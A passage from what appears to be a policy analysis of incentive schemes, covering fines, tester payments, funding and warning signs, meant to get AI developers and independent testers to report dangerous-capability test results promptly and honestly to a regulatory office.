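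Suppose a developer gets a positive result four weeks before launching a model that will earn $10 million a week. The developer thinks there is a 24.5% chance that the tester also gets a positive result, which would cause a pause costing $40 million. Reporting therefore costs the developer $9.8 million on average. If it waits until launch, its report is 21 days late. With a fine of $1 million a day and an 80% chance that the office can prove the delay, the expected fine is $16.8 million, so prompt reporting is cheaper. The smallest daily fine that works is about $584,000. It would be twice as much for a model that earned $20 million a week, so the fine should rise with expected revenue.

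A developer might instead report on time but falsely report a negative result. The lie matters only if the tester gets a positive result, in which case the two reports disagree and the office rereads the logs. If the office detects the lie 80% of the time, a $10 million fine is just enough to cancel the expected gain, because the developer usually has to pause anyway. If the office checked only after release, the fine would have to be $50 million.

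The tester has no launch to protect, so a smaller payment is enough. The principal pays a fixed $30,000 to cover each test and scores the report at $2 million a point, with a time weight for a decision expected in six months on average. If both reports arrive in month 1, the tester expects to earn about $3,500 from the score. If its result is positive, waiting another month would cost it about $1,900. An honest tester can still lose up to about $179,000 if it misses a capability that the developer's test found, so it needs to post a refundable deposit or buy insurance.

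The scheme doesn't score the developers because, even at the full $20 million a point, a month's delay after a positive result would cost a developer about $19,000, which is negligible compared with $9.8 million. The principal shouldn't score the tester either if no panel will examine the models. It can instead pay the fixed fee and occasionally include a model whose capabilities it already knows.

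The developers pay for their own tests and contribute to a common fund. Their contributions are fixed in advance and don't depend on the results. The tester costs the fund about $100,000 for three models. That is $33,500 a model, slightly less than the roughly $34,700 its report is worth to the principal. The panel, the third tests and the office cost extra. Fines go to the treasury, because the office would profit from late reports if it kept them.

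### What would go wrong, and how it would show

| Problem | How it would show | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A developer registers weak tests | Its tests come out positive much less often than the tester's on the same models | Have the office approve the methods |
| A developer tests in private before it registers | Computing records show long runs on an unregistered model version | Require registration of every run above a set size |
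| The developer and the tester drift towards the same method | They disagree on far fewer than a third of models | Assign the methods |
| Developers send punctual reports with little in them | More results are "unclear", and the office keeps asking for missing logs | Count an incomplete report as late |
| Developers don't trust the office | Employees report results before their employers do | Strengthen the limited-use promise and investigate leaks |
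| The office can't keep up | The time between the last report and the decision grows | Hire more staff or register fewer kinds of test |
| The tester raises too many false alarms | The panel confirms fewer than a quarter of the models with two positive results | Estimate the error rates again |

The main danger for any mandate is reports that arrive on time but are useless, as the example of the banks showed. They are hard to spot early because three models are too few to reveal most of these patterns. For example, two independent tests would agree on three models in a row 31% of the time, so three agreements would mean little. They would agree on ten in a row only 2% of the time, so ten agreements would be a good reason to compare the methods.
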